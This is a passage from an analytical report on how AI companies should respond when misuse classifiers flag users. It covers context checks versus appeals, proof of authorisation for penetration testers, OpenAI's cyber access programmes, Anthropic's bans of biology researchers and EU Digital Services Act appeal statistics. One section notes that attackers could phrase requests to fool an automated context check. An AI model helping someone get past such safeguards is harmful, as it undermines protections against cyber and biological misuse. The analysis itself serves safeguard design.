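The most important test is who has the information. In case A, the company has the request and the encoded message, while in case B only the tester has the contract. The company may also hold facts from outside the conversation, as Anthropic did when its records explained 95% of the high-risk flags on contractors' chats. Looking for an explanation should therefore include checking the company's records, for example to see whether the tester has already passed an identity check.

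The answer also depends on how common the legitimate cause is. If one cause produces thousands of flags, the company can write a single check for it and reuse it. People ask for base64 constantly, so a check for that request would soon save more work than it took to build. A check for a museum that catalogues old computer viruses would make less sense, since the company could just ask the museum.

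US banks have a similar duty to consider ordinary explanations. Under federal regulations (eCFR), one ground for reporting an unusual transaction is that the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation for the transaction after examining the available facts". Those facts include the transaction's background and possible purpose. The bank has to examine the facts available to it, but it doesn't have to find an explanation that only the customer could give.

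Users can't explain a flag they don't know about, so a company can't rely on them for an explanation when it hides the steps it takes. People usually notice a blocked request, but they may never learn that a company has stored a conversation for longer or that an employee has read it. Anthropic, for example, doesn't show users the results of Claude's self-assessment.

The company can't infer much from a flagged user's silence. The user may not have seen the notice, may not have the document to hand, or may not think the account is worth the trouble. Silence can be good evidence in the case Hay and Spier describe, where a defendant has perfectly reliable evidence about whether he was careful and knows he will lose if he doesn't show it. If he keeps quiet, the court can infer that he was careless.

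An explanation is weak evidence if a dishonest user can give it as easily as an honest one. If 90% of testers and 90% of attackers would type "I have authorisation", that claim doesn't change the odds of harm. If 80% of testers could produce a convincing contract but only 5% of attackers could forge one, the contract would divide the odds of harm by 16. In case A, an attacker can ask for base64 too, so the check has to decode the message as well as find the request.

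Finally, the company should consider what happens if the user doesn't reply. Under Ohio's rule, a jury that hears no evidence of self-defence never considers it. A user who doesn't reply loses one answer if the company's default is to leave the request paused, but much more if the default is a permanent ban, and they may simply have been on holiday when the notice arrived. The more harm the default would do to the user, the more the company should do to find a legitimate explanation before applying it.

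For case A, all of this favours having the company look for the explanation first. Case B is harder because the company has to rely on the tester to provide the contract. The company must still tell the tester about the flag, ask for evidence beyond the tester's word, and avoid treating silence as guilt.

### The two rules applied to 9,999 false flags

A company could check the context of every flag before acting, or act and let users appeal. The table compares these rules using the 10,089 flags from the running example, with one user per flag. All the rates are invented.

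The context check searches the conversation and the company's records for a lawful cause. It clears 80% of the harmless outputs and wrongly clears 10% of the harmful ones. Under the appeal rule, 10% of users with harmless outputs appeal, as do 10% of users with harmful ones. All appeals over harmless outputs succeed, and so do one in three appeals over harmful outputs.

| | Neither | Context check | Appeal |
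|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs cleared | 0 | 7,999 | 1,000 |
| Harmless outputs still flagged | 9,999 | 2,000 | 8,999 |
| Harmful outputs cleared by mistake | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Harmful outputs still flagged | 90 | 81 | 87 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The context check clears about 7,000 more innocent users than the appeal, but it also clears six more harmful outputs. The appeal does badly even though it never rejects an innocent user, because most innocent users don't appeal. With these numbers, a context check would clear more innocent people than the appeal as long as it cleared over 10% of false flags. So the company should still prefer it if the true figure were 30%, unless the extra harmful outputs were extremely dangerous. (Real appeal rates are a separate question, and they vary a great deal.)

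The flags are too weak to justify restricting an account under either rule. With the costs used earlier, restricting an account prevents a loss of 10,000 if the user is harmful and costs an innocent user 2,000. Restricting everyone still flagged after the context check would prevent 810,000 of losses and do about 4 million of harm. Under the appeal rule, it would prevent 870,000 and do about 18 million of harm, not counting what successful appellants lose while they wait. For the restrictions to be worthwhile, the loss prevented per harmful user would have to exceed about 49,000 after a context check, or about 207,000 with appeals alone.

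The check could also clear more harmful outputs by mistake if attackers learn which legitimate explanations it accepts and write their requests to match. If half of the harmful users managed this, it would clear at least 45 harmful outputs instead of 9. Appeals have the same weakness if reviewers accept unsupported stories, but attackers can test automated software much faster than they can test a human reviewer. So besides sampling the outputs that the check clears, the company should avoid telling users exactly which explanations the check accepts.

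### The case for making the company look first

The company chose the detector and its threshold. Anthropic, for example, set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers knowing that they would flag many benign requests. There may be good reasons for such a wide margin, but it's unfair to protect everyone by making wrongly flagged users show that their requests were legitimate. If the company has to look for legitimate explanations itself, it also has a reason to reduce false flags, since each one adds to its work.

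Relying on users to object also favours people who are good at objecting. A confident professional with a company lawyer will probably appeal. A teenager, someone writing in a second language, or a person whose flagged conversation was about sexual abuse may give up the account rather than appeal, and the company will then never hear an explanation that may be just as good.

This argument is very strong when the company already has the legitimate explanation. If an employee can see from the previous line that the user asked for base64, it would be absurd to suspend the account and wait for the user to say so.

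### The case for making the user explain

In case B, the tester could settle with one message whether the exploit is part of an authorised test, which software can only infer. A language model asked to find an innocent reason for an exploit will almost always find one, because any exploit might be part of such a test. If the company clears every flag that could have a lawful explanation, it will clear nearly every attacker too.

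Courts often place the burden of proof on the person who has easy access to the evidence. Hay and Spier give the example of a debtor who claims to have paid already. The debtor can produce a receipt, while the lender would struggle to show that no payment was made. In US tax courts, taxpayers generally bear the burden because they have better access to their own financial records. The tester can produce a contract much as the debtor can produce a receipt.

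Asking the user also gives them some control. A tester may prefer sending one page of a contract to having the company search their old conversations for clues about their job. The company can withhold a dangerous exploit while it tries to work out who the user is.

These are good reasons to ask the user about a fact that only the user knows, provided the company tells them about the flag and does little harm while it waits for an answer. Pausing the request meets both conditions. A ban does much more harm while the user gathers evidence, and it may cut off their access to old conversations that would have helped.

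### A burden that moves

The company can draw on both arguments by shifting the burden of explanation as it learns more. After a flag, it checks for known lawful causes. If it finds none, it tells the user what kind of output it flagged and asks for an explanation. It then decides on all the evidence, including anything in the user's favour from the first check.

In case A, the process normally ends with the context check. If the decoded message is harmless, the user never hears about the flag and no employee reads anything. If it contains malicious code, the concern becomes the code rather than the encoding, and the company needs to know about the code.

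In case B, the check may show that the tester described a client and a scope, but it can't confirm either. The company withholds the exploit and asks for evidence of permission. If the tester sends a contract covering the right systems and dates, the company releases the exploit or at least drops the concern about the account. If the tester sends nothing, the company continues to withhold the exploit, but it doesn't ban the tester unless it has other evidence of misuse, such as a target that appears to belong to a stranger.

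Suppose the company asks everyone still flagged after the context check in the table for an explanation. Of the 2,000 users with harmless outputs, 60% reply with good evidence. Of the 81 with harmful outputs, 5% send a convincing forgery. Clearing those users leaves about 800 harmless outputs and 77 harmful ones, a precision of 8.8%. That is above the break-even probability of about 6.5% for having an employee read a conversation when the possible loss is 1,000. The original flags (0.9%) and those left after the context check (3.9%) were below it. But 8.8% is still well below the 17% needed to restrict an account.

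In this example, the lack of a good answer is weak evidence of harm. 
It occurs with 95% of harmful users and 40% of innocent ones, so it multiplies the odds of harm by only about 2.4. If most users never saw the question, the lack of a good answer would add almost no evidence.

The order of the steps also reduces the burden on users, because the company questions about 2,080 people instead of 10,089. If each reply took ten minutes, users would spend a total of about 350 hours answering instead of about 1,680. But the company mistakenly clears about 13 harmful outputs across the two stages, so this process is unsuitable if any one of them could lead to a catastrophe.

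Hay and Spier noticed that the order in which courts take up questions can change who should bear the burden of proof. In an accident case, a court may first hear evidence that the defendant was careless. That makes it less likely that the victim was careless too, which strengthens the argument for making the defendant prove the victim's carelessness. Similarly, a context check that finds no ordinary cause makes a lawful explanation a little less likely. More importantly, the lawful explanations that remain are mostly ones the company couldn't find by itself.

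People who control the evidence tend to show the parts that help them, so a company that stops asking once it gets a good answer may miss the rest. In the US liver transplant system, sicker patients get priority, and transplant centres report the patients' test results. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites research showing that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting those that lower it.

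Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez modelled a decision-maker who relies on evidence from someone with a stake in the result. When that person could gain by hiding bad results, the best policy is often to ask for more evidence after a favourable report. Someone whose first result was bad will volunteer any better news, but someone whose first result was good has no reason to mention that things have got worse. For example, a tester whose contract satisfied the company in May has no reason to announce that the client cancelled it in June. The company should therefore ask again before it relies on the contract for another dangerous request.

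An important limit of the model is that nobody in it can forge evidence. A contract is much easier to fake than a blood test that a hospital has recorded. Repeated requests also wear honest users down, so the company should ask for a new fact, such as whether the dates still apply, instead of demanding the same document every week.

The company should sometimes act without asking the user for an explanation. If a user appears about to attack someone, people could die while the company waits for an answer, and the question might warn the attacker. The company can still check the conversation for signs of fiction or joking before it calls the police. Reporting child abuse material can't depend on the user's reply either, because the law requires the company to report it.

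### Is looking for an explanation an intrusion too?

A company that looks for an innocent explanation has to read more than the flagged text. Someone who objects to monitoring might reasonably say that this makes matters worse, because the company ends up studying the whole conversation when the detector flagged only one block of code, even if the wider search is meant to help the user.

In case A, the extra intrusion is very small if the software returns only "explained" or "not explained" and deletes everything else. In the example, the context check spares 80% of innocent users the next step. If that step is an employee's reading, with an assumed harm of 50, the check prevents an average harm of 40 per innocent user. These users are better off with the check unless its own harm exceeds 40, which is almost as much as the harm of an employee's reading.

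The objection is much stronger if the company searches widely. To find the tester's contract, it could read months of old conversations, look up the tester's employer and examine files from other projects. This search would probably reveal more than the exploit did, and might still not find the contract. The company's duty to look should therefore cover only the flagged conversation and records it already keeps for a related purpose, such as a list of approved testers. If these don't contain a legitimate explanation, the company should ask the tester for one.

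Companies should also limit what they do with unrelated information the check turns up. A search for evidence of a client might reveal that the tester is looking for a new job or has a drug problem. If the company stores these facts or uses them to raise new flags, the check becomes a general investigation of someone who may have done nothing wrong.

Asking the user is also an intrusion. The tester may have promised to keep the client's name secret, and a list of systems with suspected weaknesses would be useful to a criminal. The tester could black out the name and show only the dates and the kind of work allowed, but then the company couldn't ask the client whether the contract was real.

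## How can users show that flagged work is legitimate?

When the tester in case B explains an exploit, a signed contract is stronger evidence than "I have permission", because an attacker would find a contract harder to supply. Proof of identity is another kind of evidence, which OpenAI began asking some programmers for in February 2026.

### Cheap talk and proof

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without effort or penalty and the listener can't check it. A bare claim to have permission is cheap talk, so a company that released exploits to anyone who made one would not keep them from people willing to lie.

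Unverified claims can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A tester who tells the AI system which version of a program the client runs has no reason to lie, because a wrong answer would produce a useless exploit. But an attacker has an incentive to lie about having permission.

A claim is also more useful if later events could contradict it. Suppose the tester names the three servers that the contract covers. An attacker can name three servers too, but if the next request targets a fourth, the company can see that it contradicts the claim, which it couldn't if the user had said only "I have authorisation". So the company should ask for specific claims, even when it can't check them yet.

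Proof is evidence that honest users can supply much more easily than liars, if liars can supply it at all. For example, the company could give the tester a random code and ask the client to display it on the server under test. Whoever runs the server can do this in minutes, while an outsider would have to break in first. Search engines already use a similar method to confirm who runs a website. This check wouldn't expose an intruder who already controls the server, but it would stop most people who falsely claim to have a client. The tester could also keep the contract private.

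### When silence becomes suspicious

If proof is easy to supply, a company might reasonably wonder why someone hasn't supplied it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but can't fake the proof. A sceptical buyer should assume that a seller who says nothing has the worst product.

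The same reasoning applies to flagged users. Suppose there are five equally large groups, and each user has a document that accurately shows how likely their work is to be lawful: 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. Sending the document has no drawback in itself. If nobody sends one, the company treats everyone as average, at 60%. The users at 100% and 80% therefore gain by sending theirs. The average among the remaining users falls to 40%, so the users at 60% send theirs too. The average then falls to 30%, so the users at 40% do the same. Only the 20% group stays silent, and the company can infer that any user who sends nothing is at 20%.

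The chain stops early if sending proof has a drawback. Suppose users dislike sending the document as much as losing 25 percentage points of trust. The 100% group still sends it, and so does the 80% group once the first group has left. The silent users now average 40%, so someone in the 60% group would gain only 20 points by sending the document. That isn't enough, and the three remaining groups stay silent. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) studies this problem using the example of companies that would reveal secrets to competitors if they published their news. A tester whose contract names a client has much the same problem.

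Some honest people have no proof. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can withhold bad news if investors think the managers may have no news. The table applies this idea to 1,000 lawful testers and 10 attackers, all flagged, assuming that no attacker can forge proof and that every tester who has proof sends it. Before anyone responds, about 1% of the flagged users are attackers.

| Lawful testers without usable proof | Silent testers | Silent attackers | Chance that a silent user is an attacker |
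|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 30% | 300 | 10 | 3% |

In the table, half of the users who supply no proof are innocent, even when 99% of lawful testers can prove their case. If a company makes proof easier to supply, it helps most testers, but the few who still can't supply it look more suspicious.

### Rerouting at OpenAI in February 2026

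OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets, according to the definition quoted by the blogger thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and was acting as a precaution, Fortune (2026) reported.

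OpenAI knew that its flags would also catch legitimate work. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix them or to attack a system that runs the same code.

When its detectors picked up suspicious activity, OpenAI sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Affected users could regain access to the newer model by joining a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals joined by verifying their identity online, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. According to thezvi, OpenAI also tracked a risk level for each account and required identity checks from people who often used the model for work that could be either defensive or harmful.

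Some users didn't know any of this had happened. On 12 February, a subscriber reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different, and that detailed logs showed GPT-5.2 was answering. According to a later comment in the thread, the problem returned even though the user had verified their identity. This is only an anecdote, but OpenAI's guide confirms that at first only a test version of its command-line tool told users about rerouting, with notices elsewhere due within days. Until those notices appeared, a user could fail to supply proof because nobody had asked for it.

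One commenter said that a bug had wrongly flagged some users and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. That is hearsay, though OpenAI did warn that its detectors might occasionally flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. If a detector wrongly flags an ordinary program, checking the programmer's identity doesn't correct the error. The user needs a way to report it, and OpenAI provided a feedback command for this. But OpenAI advertised the identity check as the way to regain access, so some people may have handed over identity documents because of a fault in its software.

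OpenAI acknowledged that Trusted Access "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Suppose a tester asks for one exploit and then 99 ordinary programming tasks. An account-level check could send all 99 tasks to the weaker model. A request-level check would affect only the exploit, so the tester would have much less need to prove that their work is legitimate.

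Checking requests one at a time can miss misuse spread across several requests. A company can reduce this problem by using the account's history to decide which requests to examine closely, without downgrading everything the user does.

### What identity proves and what authorisation proves

An identity check shows who is using the account. In case B, the company also needs to know whether the client has allowed this test, on these servers, this week. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) says that to widen access, OpenAI needs more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

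| Evidence from the tester | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I have authorisation" | Almost nothing | Everything in dispute |
| Passport and selfie | The person's identity | Their job, client and target |
| Confirmation from an employer | That the person does security work | Whether this job is allowed |
| Contract with servers and dates | Permission for this job, if genuine | Forgery, or later cancellation |
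| Code displayed on the server | Control of the target | Whether an intruder already has control |

Verifying identity is still useful because it makes it harder for a banned person to come back under another name and lets the police find someone who commits a crime. Both may deter an attacker who would use an anonymous account. Suppose 90% of testers and 30% of attackers would pass an identity check. Passing it then divides the odds of harm by three, compared with 16 for the contract in the earlier example.

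A qualified tester with a real passport can still break into a system that no client has authorized them to test, and an identity check can't detect this. OpenAI's abuse policy covers this case by defining abuse to include security work that goes "in excess of granted authorization".

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards. Approved defenders got a version that refused less often when they analysed malware or checked that a fix worked. Penetration testing and exploit development, the work in case B, belonged to a third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said this first version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and was mainly trained to be more permissive. A tester who qualifies therefore mostly gains permission to use abilities the ordinary model already has.

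Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they plan to do. OpenAI says that approval isn't automatic, that no purchase or commercial contract guarantees it, and that the third level may need separate approval. Members may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. But the published list of what applicants may have to provide doesn't include the client's permission for each job.

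For any particular job, OpenAI seems to rely largely on the tester's promise to stay within the rules, backed by monitoring. Testers who have proved their identity can lose access that was hard to get if they break the promise. That makes it more credible than a promise with no penalty for breaking it, but still weaker than evidence about the job itself.

Verification also makes an account more valuable to steal, because whoever takes it over benefits from the verified tester's good record. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members using its most permissive cyber models to turn on login protection that resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details). Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system had such protection.

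### OpenAI's API rules in November 2026

Businesses often use OpenAI's API to send requests to its models from their own software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of late November 2026, explains what happens when the API's detectors find suspicious activity. The rules apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model while it reviews the activity. The customer's software then receives an error message that names the cyber policy. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic, but warns that it is still calibrating the safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

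How many people lose access depends on whether the customer's software identifies each user separately. Suppose a company offers a programming assistant to 500 people and one of them triggers the detector. If the company sends all requests under one name, OpenAI can't tell the users apart and may cut off all 500. If the company attaches a different identifier to each person's requests, OpenAI may cut off only the person who triggered the detector, after human review and warnings.

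This protects the other 499 with very little loss of privacy. The identifier has to be unique to one user, but it can be a random code, so OpenAI needn't learn anyone's name. However, users rely on the company offering the product to set it up, and may not know whether it has. If it hasn't, a lawful tester could lose access because of what a stranger did with the same product, and no proof about the tester's own work would address the reason for the suspension.

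Customers under a Zero Data Retention arrangement, whose requests OpenAI doesn't normally keep, also face checks on individual requests. The API may return an error for a suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer. If enough suspicious activity accumulates, OpenAI may still restrict the user or the whole organisation. OpenAI notes that Codex has different safeguards, so these rules don't show whether OpenAI carried out its February plan there.

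Customers who think OpenAI has restricted them by mistake can contact support if they need access back before the 7-day restriction ends. A week is half of the two weeks left on the tester's contract in case B.

By November, OpenAI also distinguished more carefully between kinds of approval. It ties approval for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, to one person or service, one project, one model and one product. The higher level, Daybreak Red, requires a separate decision. Verifying an identity or having Blue access doesn't by itself give anyone access to a specialist model.

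OpenAI leaves the limits of each job to the customer. It advises businesses whose AI systems can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the system carries it out. It also advises them to block unauthorised actions, ask a person about ambiguous ones and keep a log. This seems sensible because the tester's employer has the contract and OpenAI doesn't. But it works only if the employer is honest and careful, and a criminal group would not restrict itself. An honest employer may later be able to use the log to show OpenAI what the tester did and which systems the contract covered.

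### Who can't supply the proof?

In February, a user complained in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that access required a government identity document and a selfie video, even for someone paying $2,400 a year. Many professionals could provide these in a few minutes, but the requirement excludes people without an accepted document, including some refugees, and may exclude people whose document no longer matches their name or appearance. Others have an accepted document but don't want to give a company a video of their face.

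Independent researchers may be able to prove their identity but have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, but one factor it considers is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A large security company can point to its customers and staff, while a student who has found a serious flaw in a popular program may have nothing comparable. The student may also have no client, because much useful research starts with curiosity about software that anyone can download.

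The programme also excludes people who use AI through somebody else's product. Approved organisations can't pass their access on to customers, and OpenAI wants them to use a workspace reserved for internal security work. These rules stop a company from proving its identity and then selling access to people OpenAI has never checked. But a freelance tester whose usual tools run on another company's account gets no benefit from that company's approval.

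Identity verification is riskier for people who need anonymity. A researcher studying a government's spyware may fear that a record linking their name to the work will leak, or that a court will order the company to hand it over. Refusing to verify is a sensible precaution for them, and it is only weak evidence that the research is harmful. Approval also doesn't include Zero Data Retention, so the researcher may have to both reveal their name and let OpenAI store the work.

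A company could accept other evidence from these people. A university or professional body could confirm that someone is a qualified researcher without revealing their name, or a client could display a code on its server. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, described earlier, lets eligible business customers choose what content to send when they explain a flag. None of these options suits everyone, and each gives attackers another thing to fake. Still, the more kinds of proof a company accepts, the fewer honest people will leave a flag unexplained.

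Withholding a dangerous exploit from an anonymous user can be reasonable, but moving all of that user's ordinary programming to a weaker model is much harder to justify, because the missing proof of legitimacy is irrelevant to most of that work.

### Anthropic's bans on biology researchers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The people involved were working scientists who had hidden facts about themselves or their work. Anthropic banned their accounts but did "not assert that they intended harm".

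One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work could help people develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but a military institute would carry out the work. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

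In another case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The results might help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create a dangerous one. A third user got help with a grant application about how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. That user's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so banning it would also have cut off people who weren't involved in the research.

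The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One explicitly aimed to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the data also covered compounds that cause paralysis. The other told Claude to keep the names of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biology classifier left most of this work alone because the company had built it mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

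Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* attributes the bans to sensitive research combined with concealment. Anthropic gives a narrower reason for the bans in the two toxin cases, saying the researchers used Claude from places where it doesn't offer its services. Anthropic could establish this without knowing the research's purpose, so these bans don't show that it found the research harmful.

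Public coverage can easily blur this distinction. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't say the scientists meant harm, but the headline links them to weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company withheld the names of the researchers and institutions. Anthropic says identifying them could expose them to harm, which is a good reason, but withholding the names also prevents outsiders from checking the account. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified".

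### What does concealment show?

How strongly concealment suggests harm depends on what else the person might be hiding. Anyone using Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location, whether they are designing a weapon or studying malaria, so among users in that country, hiding it is almost no evidence of a harmful purpose.

The disclosure argument doesn't apply to them either, because it depends on honest users gaining by showing the truth. A malaria researcher who revealed their location would lose access, however good the research was.

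Suppose 1% of a group of biologists are doing dangerous work. If everyone in the group has to hide their location to use the system, the chance that a person hiding it is dangerous remains 1%. Now suppose the service is available in another group's country, and 1% of that group are also doing dangerous work. If half of the dangerous researchers hide their identity but only 2% of the others do, a dangerous researcher is 25 times as likely to hide it. The chance that a researcher is dangerous then rises from 1% to about 20% if they hide their identity. That could easily justify a closer look, though most of the people hiding their identity would still be innocent.

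Anthropic offers some indirect evidence that hidden users are often doing ordinary work. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, while some had notable potential for harmful use. The evidence is indirect because Anthropic doesn't say how many of these users had hidden their location or identity. The finding also suggests that a connection to a suspect institution, like concealment, is a non-specific signal.

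Hiding the subject of the research is more worrying than hiding a location, because Anthropic's geographic rules don't explain it. It also matters who the person was hiding the information from. The researcher who wanted vague descriptions was writing progress reports for a national research programme. The request might point to a weapons project, but people also leave details out of reports to protect a patent, stay ahead of rivals or comply with secrecy rules, so the request isn't clear evidence that the researcher was trying to deceive Anthropic.

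The chikungunya case is stronger because the application both described work that could make a virus more dangerous and named a military institute while presenting the researchers as civilians. But military laboratories also develop vaccines for soldiers. These facts justify refusing to help with the experiments and investigating further, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

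Better proof of identity or authorisation wouldn't necessarily settle such a case. In case B, the client's permission makes the test legitimate. But a biologist could have a genuine letter from a state institute and still be working on something dangerous, because the institute may be the source of the danger. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could have passed an identity check, produced an authentic research grant and sincerely described the work as harmless.

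Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users that check accounts and institutions and store some data. Such programmes would probably help many hospital and university researchers whose requests now trigger a classifier. For the most dangerous experiments, the company would also need to ask what the results would let someone do, and it may have to refuse some requests even from people who pass every check.

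## Do wrongly flagged people get the error corrected?

The tester in case B can clear up a false flag only if the company tells them about it and then reads the reply. Anyone who leaves the explanation to users assumes that innocent people will learn of the flag, object, and reach somebody willing to look again. European law now gives users of many online services rights along these lines, and companies have to publish how often complaints succeed. Many people who complain win, but we can learn little from the figures about those who never complain. University disputes over AI detectors show in more detail what one person has to do to prove their innocence.

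### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services moderate what their users post and store. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires companies to give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content, suspend all or part of a service, or close an account because the user's material is illegal or breaks their terms. The user must receive the statement no later than when the restriction begins. It must include the facts the company relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision.

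Article 20 gives users a right to complain to the company itself. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains information indicating that the user's conduct doesn't justify the measure. The user must therefore raise the legitimate explanation, but only after receiving a statement of reasons to answer. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't rest "solely" on automated means. This safeguard is limited, because one employee could supervise software that handles thousands of complaints.

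Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the platform pays for the procedure and users generally pay nothing. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith. Some of these writers work for User Rights, one of the dispute bodies, and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success.

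### Which AI services does it cover?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) requires all hosting services, meaning services that store information for their users, to give reasons. The rights to complain and to go to an outside body come under the rules for online platforms, which also make users' material available to the public, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Small firms are exempt from those platform rules.

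This scheme fits chatbots badly. OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and its developer forum look like platforms, because people publish things there. A private conversation with ChatGPT is stored but not published, so its user has a good argument for a statement of reasons and a weaker one for the other two rights. Even the argument under Article 17 is disputable, because that article concerns information that the user provided, and in case B the detector flagged an exploit that the AI system wrote at the user's request.

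On 31 August 2026, the EU placed an AI chatbot, ChatGPT, under the DSA's strictest rules for the first time (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The Commission classed it as a very large search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159 million search users are only part of its audience and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system".

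The new duties, which apply from January 2027, include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. They could reveal that a detector often flags innocent people. But the designation doesn't make a private chat an online platform, so it doesn't by itself give a banned user the right to an outside ruling.

OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and promises to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. Under its general policy, OpenAI "may" notify users of an enforcement action and the reasons for it, but Article 17 requires it to do both where the article applies. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI said that it generally let users appeal account closures and that a person reviewed those appeals.

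### How often do complaints succeed?

Users have appealed 165 million content moderation decisions directly to online platforms since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Later figures are higher but vary widely between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was under 10% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and over 93% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. These totals include many disputes about advertisements and goods for sale, which have little in common with a ban for writing exploit code.

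In the same six months, users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, roughly one for every 1,800 complaints the platforms had rejected. Many of the rejected complaints were probably about deleted comments that weren't worth the time to defend. Still, the right to go to an outside body can't correct many errors directly when so few people use it.

Those who do go to an outside body often win by default, because the platform fails to send the material the body needs to examine. Maynard's finding that 85.5% of decided disputes went against the platform is therefore misleading as a measure of how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates default rulings from decisions made after reviewing the content. The centre, a dispute body that handles complaints about six social media services, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026.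 In 7,378 of them, it never received the content and found for the user by default. Where it did review the content, it overruled the platform 59% of the time, compared with 88% when default rulings are included.

The 59% also includes people who wanted the platform to take down somebody else's post. The centre's results differ by the type of dispute:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overruled |
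|---|---|---|
| Suspension of their account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of their content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A refusal to remove content they had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The first row is the closest to a ban by an AI company, but it is also the least reliable. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, so fewer than 3% of them led to a decision on the evidence. Platforms chose which files to send, and they may have sent them more readily when the violation was obvious. People who lost their accounts through a clear mistake may be among the thousands whose evidence nobody outside the platform has seen.

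A default win can also achieve very little. Eder and colleagues report that in cases before User Rights, TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's services. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and less than 7% of Meta cases.

The same figures give some support to asking users to explain. User Rights first passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision without a ruling. This settled 35.8% of completed cases, in which the user already had a good explanation and the company only needed to read it. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

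OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which leaves the figures to separate tables, explains that OpenAI lists warnings under the heading for suspended service and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several. Suppose 100 users lose access, 9,900 get a warning, and 50 of those who lost access appeal. Dividing appeals by "suspensions" would give an appeal rate of 0.5%, although half of the users who were actually suspended appealed.

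### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

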